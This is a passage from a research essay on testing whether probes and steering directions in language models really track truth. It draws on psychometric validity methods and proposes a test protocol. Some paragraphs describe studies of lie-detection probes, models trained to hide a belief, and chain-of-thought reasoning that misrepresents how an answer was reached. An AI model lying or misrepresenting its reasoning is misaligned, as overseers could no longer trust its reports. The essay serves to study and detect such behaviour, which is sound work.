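According to Farquhar and colleagues, Burns replies that only a few features in a model will behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Nobody has counted these features, so the disagreement remains open. But even with a short list, researchers would need a way to recognise the right feature. In a 2022 companion post to the CCS paper, Burns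 defends unsupervised methods as more scalable and hopes to recover beliefs that go beyond human knowledge. People couldn't check the candidate features against known answers on such questions.

Another response, from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), is to repair the method by grouping similar pairs of texts and subtracting the averages within each group. If the "Banana" pairs form one group, the combined feature is the same as "the answer is Yes" within that group, so the subtraction removes it. This should work when the distraction creates clear groups, but subtler distractions may not.

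Later tests suggest that the problem extends beyond CCS. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods on political statements labelled for both truth and political leaning. Most methods picked up the leaning even when the prompt was clearly about truth. They also tested methods on a mix of mathematics and political opinions that have no correct answer. Many methods were at least as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics, and one classified every liberal answer as correct (*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, 2026).

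Removing the labels removes the labelling rule, but the direction then depends on which feature is most prominent. With or without labels, researchers need further evidence about what the direction tracks.

### How psychologists test a test

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explain in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* how to gather such evidence when no single measurement can serve as the final standard. In their example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation is all we need to predict sweaty palms, but if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, we have to consider other explanations for the correlation, such as academic ambition.

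The explanations make different predictions. Anxiety should also show up as tension that friends notice and as poorer thinking when a student receives painful electric shocks, while ambition should be related to career goals. If the scores correlate with both anxiety measures and not with career goals, anxiety becomes the better explanation. A truth direction can be tested the same way, by finding cases where truth predicts different results from hedging or from common belief.

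Cronbach and Meehl also explain how a measure can become better than the standard used to develop it. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of touch, but we now trust the thermometer when the two disagree. A truth direction could similarly be right where a label is wrong, as with TruthfulQA's outdated answer about cannabis in Asia. A researcher would need independent evidence to conclude this, because when a probe disagrees with a label, the probe is normally wrong.

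Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into a procedure. They recommend measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing the correlations. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree (convergent validity). Measures of different traits should agree less, even when they use the same method, which is part of discriminant validity.

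They show how misleading this can be with a 1934 study of schoolchildren. When classmates rated one another, courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test, and the honesty ratings at only 0.12 with honesty scores from the same kind of test. The ratings apparently reflected a general impression of each child more than either trait. Someone who saw only the 0.74 correlation might have concluded that courteous children tend to be honest.

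### Two properties in two formats

The same approach works for steering if we compare changes in scores instead of correlations. The table below uses invented numbers for two properties, accuracy and hedging, in two formats, multiple choice and free answers. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. In free answers, hedging is the share of questions the model declines to answer. In multiple choice, hedging is the share of a separate set of items on which the model chooses the cautious option. Each of these items has two options that state the same fact, one bluntly and one cautiously.

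| Measure (invented figures) | No steering | Steering moves truth | Steering moves hedging | Steering moves multiple-choice skill only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, multiple choice | 60% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Accuracy, free answers | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Hedging, multiple choice | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Hedging, free answers | 5% | 5% | 25% | 5% |
| TruthfulQA-style truthfulness, free answers | 55% | 65% | 65% | 55% |

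If steering acts on truth, accuracy rises in both formats and hedging stays the same. If it acts on hedging, the model hedges more in both formats and gives fewer right answers. The last row can't distinguish these two cases because it adds right answers and refusals together, as TruthfulQA's rule does. The share of wrong answers can't distinguish them either, since it is 35% in both. The final column shows a gain that comes from the format, like the general impression in the classmates' ratings.

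Real steering will probably change several things at once. Suppose it has half the effect on truth and half the effect on hedging, and the two effects add up. Accuracy in free answers then stays at 50%, because the 5 points gained from truth cancel the 5 lost to refusals. Refusals rise to 15%, so the truthfulness score is again 65%. Steering would seem to do nothing if we looked only at accuracy in free answers, and would seem clearly successful if we looked only at truthfulness. Multiple-choice accuracy of 65% and a hedging score of 30% show that it affected both truth and hedging.

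These patterns hold only if the multiple-choice options are equally cautious. If the true options contain more hedges, a hedging direction will raise multiple-choice accuracy too. Requiring no change in hedging would be too strict, because a model that recognises its own errors should hedge more when it is likely to be wrong. Hedging scores therefore need to be reported separately for the questions the unsteered model got right and those it got wrong.

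### A test protocol

A good test would hold out a whole labelling rule as well as new questions. For example, researchers could learn a direction from TruthfulQA, fix its strength, and test it on short answers graded by SimpleQA's rule and on passages that contradict known facts. They should state the expected results in advance, because a direction that tracks truth shouldn't improve every score. If a passage places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, steering towards truth should make "Paris" more likely, which would reduce faithfulness to the passage. A direction that raised both the short-answer score and the faithfulness score would more likely be tracking something else, such as attention to the question.

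Research on lie detection offers a partial precedent. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on one type of lie and tests them on others. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) shows why such tests matter, using probes that detect when a model's written reasoning misrepresents how it reached its answer. Examples produced on instruction were the easiest to detect, with significant results in all seven models, but probes trained on them failed on both annotator-labelled sets. Probes trained on messier examples, produced by giving the model hints, transferred in some settings. Larger models need such tests too. Cooney and colleagues found that lie detectors improved with model capability across 31 models prompted to lie, but the same activation-based detectors did much worse on models trained to hide a belief.

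The test data should also break the link between truth and each likely substitute.

| Substitute for truth | Test items | Expected effect of steering towards truth |
|---|---|---|
| Common belief | Misconceptions whose corrections are plain, affirmative statements | The correction becomes more likely |
| Likelihood | True statements in unlikely wording, including negations | The model accepts them more often |
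| The user's expectation | Questions from users who prefer a false answer | The right answer becomes more likely |
| Hedging | Equal numbers of cautious and blunt options among true and false answers | True options gain whether cautious or blunt |
| A supplied text | Passages that contradict known facts | The passage's answer becomes less likely |

Role-play provides another test. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same character. Comparing a character's false answers with an ordinary assistant's true ones is an easier test, because a probe can succeed by detecting the character.

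When conditions differ, researchers should apply one fixed direction to all of them before training a new probe for each, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends for honest and deceptive prompts. A probe trained only on prompts that the model answers honestly can't separate the true answer from the answer the model is supposed to give, because the two are always the same. It can therefore score below chance on deceptive prompts even if the model still represents the truth. Training on both kinds of prompt separates the two answers, much as adding negated statements does.

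Probe results also need wording-only baselines, including one trained on the source dataset and tested on the new one. A baseline given only the question would show whether the probe is merely detecting difficult subjects. For written answers, researchers should report how often the model is right, is wrong and declines to answer, because a combined score hides the differences between these outcomes.

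Finally, researchers should compare the steering direction with other directions of the same length. In the two-coordinate example, the mean-difference direction (2, 4) has length √20, or about 4.47, so the matching hedging direction is (0, 4.47). Adding it moves the average false answer from (−1, −2) to (−1, 2.47), which makes it more hedged than the average true answer but leaves it just as false. If this raises the dataset's score as much as the original direction does, the original direction's gain is not evidence that it made answers truer. Removing the hedging part of the original direction leaves (2, 0), and if adding this produced more correct answers, that would be much better evidence.

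In a real model, researchers would have to learn the hedging direction from pairs of sentences that state the same fact, one cautiously and one bluntly. Intervening along several random directions, with vectors of the same length, would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any direction. Vectors of the same length can still disturb the model by different amounts, so it would also help to report how much each one worsens the model's predictions of ordinary text.

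All of these steps can be done with existing methods, but together they require far more data than a single benchmark score does. The held-out labelling rule and the separate counts are probably the most important, since both can be added to an existing steering experiment without any retraining.

### When one domain is enough

A practical objection is that this standard is too strict. A model may have no single representation of truth, and many users don't need one. A hospital that wants to catch errors in drug information doesn't need its probe to work on geography or fiction.

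Herrmann and Levinstein's account allows for this view. They treat uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, because a representation that works the same way everywhere is easier for people to find and use. They accept that a model that tracks truth piecemeal has beliefs in some sense, though not a single belief-like representation. Better tools might make a scattered representation usable, for example by predicting which layer to read for each kind of sentence.

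Cronbach and Meehl's distinction between prediction and explanation also supports the objection. An employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as scores on a block test predict something useful about the job. Similarly, a probe that relies on answer length could be a good error detector if long answers are wrong more often in the setting where people use it.

This defence permits claims about a stated model, kind of question and grading rule. The hospital could say that its probe catches 80% of the errors that pharmacists find in answers about dosage, while flagging 5% of correct answers. A developer could say that steering raises the share of right answers to tax questions from 60% to 68% without increasing refusals. Both claims need to be tested on fresh data from the same setting. They also need retesting whenever the model, the users or the style of the answers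 changes, because the link that the tool relies on may disappear.

Success in one domain doesn't show that the model has become more truthful in general, or that the probe reads what the model believes. It also doesn't justify using the tool on questions that nobody can grade, because the only evidence of the tool's reliability comes from graded examples in the same domain. Using it on those questions would also require evidence that the direction still tracks truth when the familiar proxies for truth no longer do.
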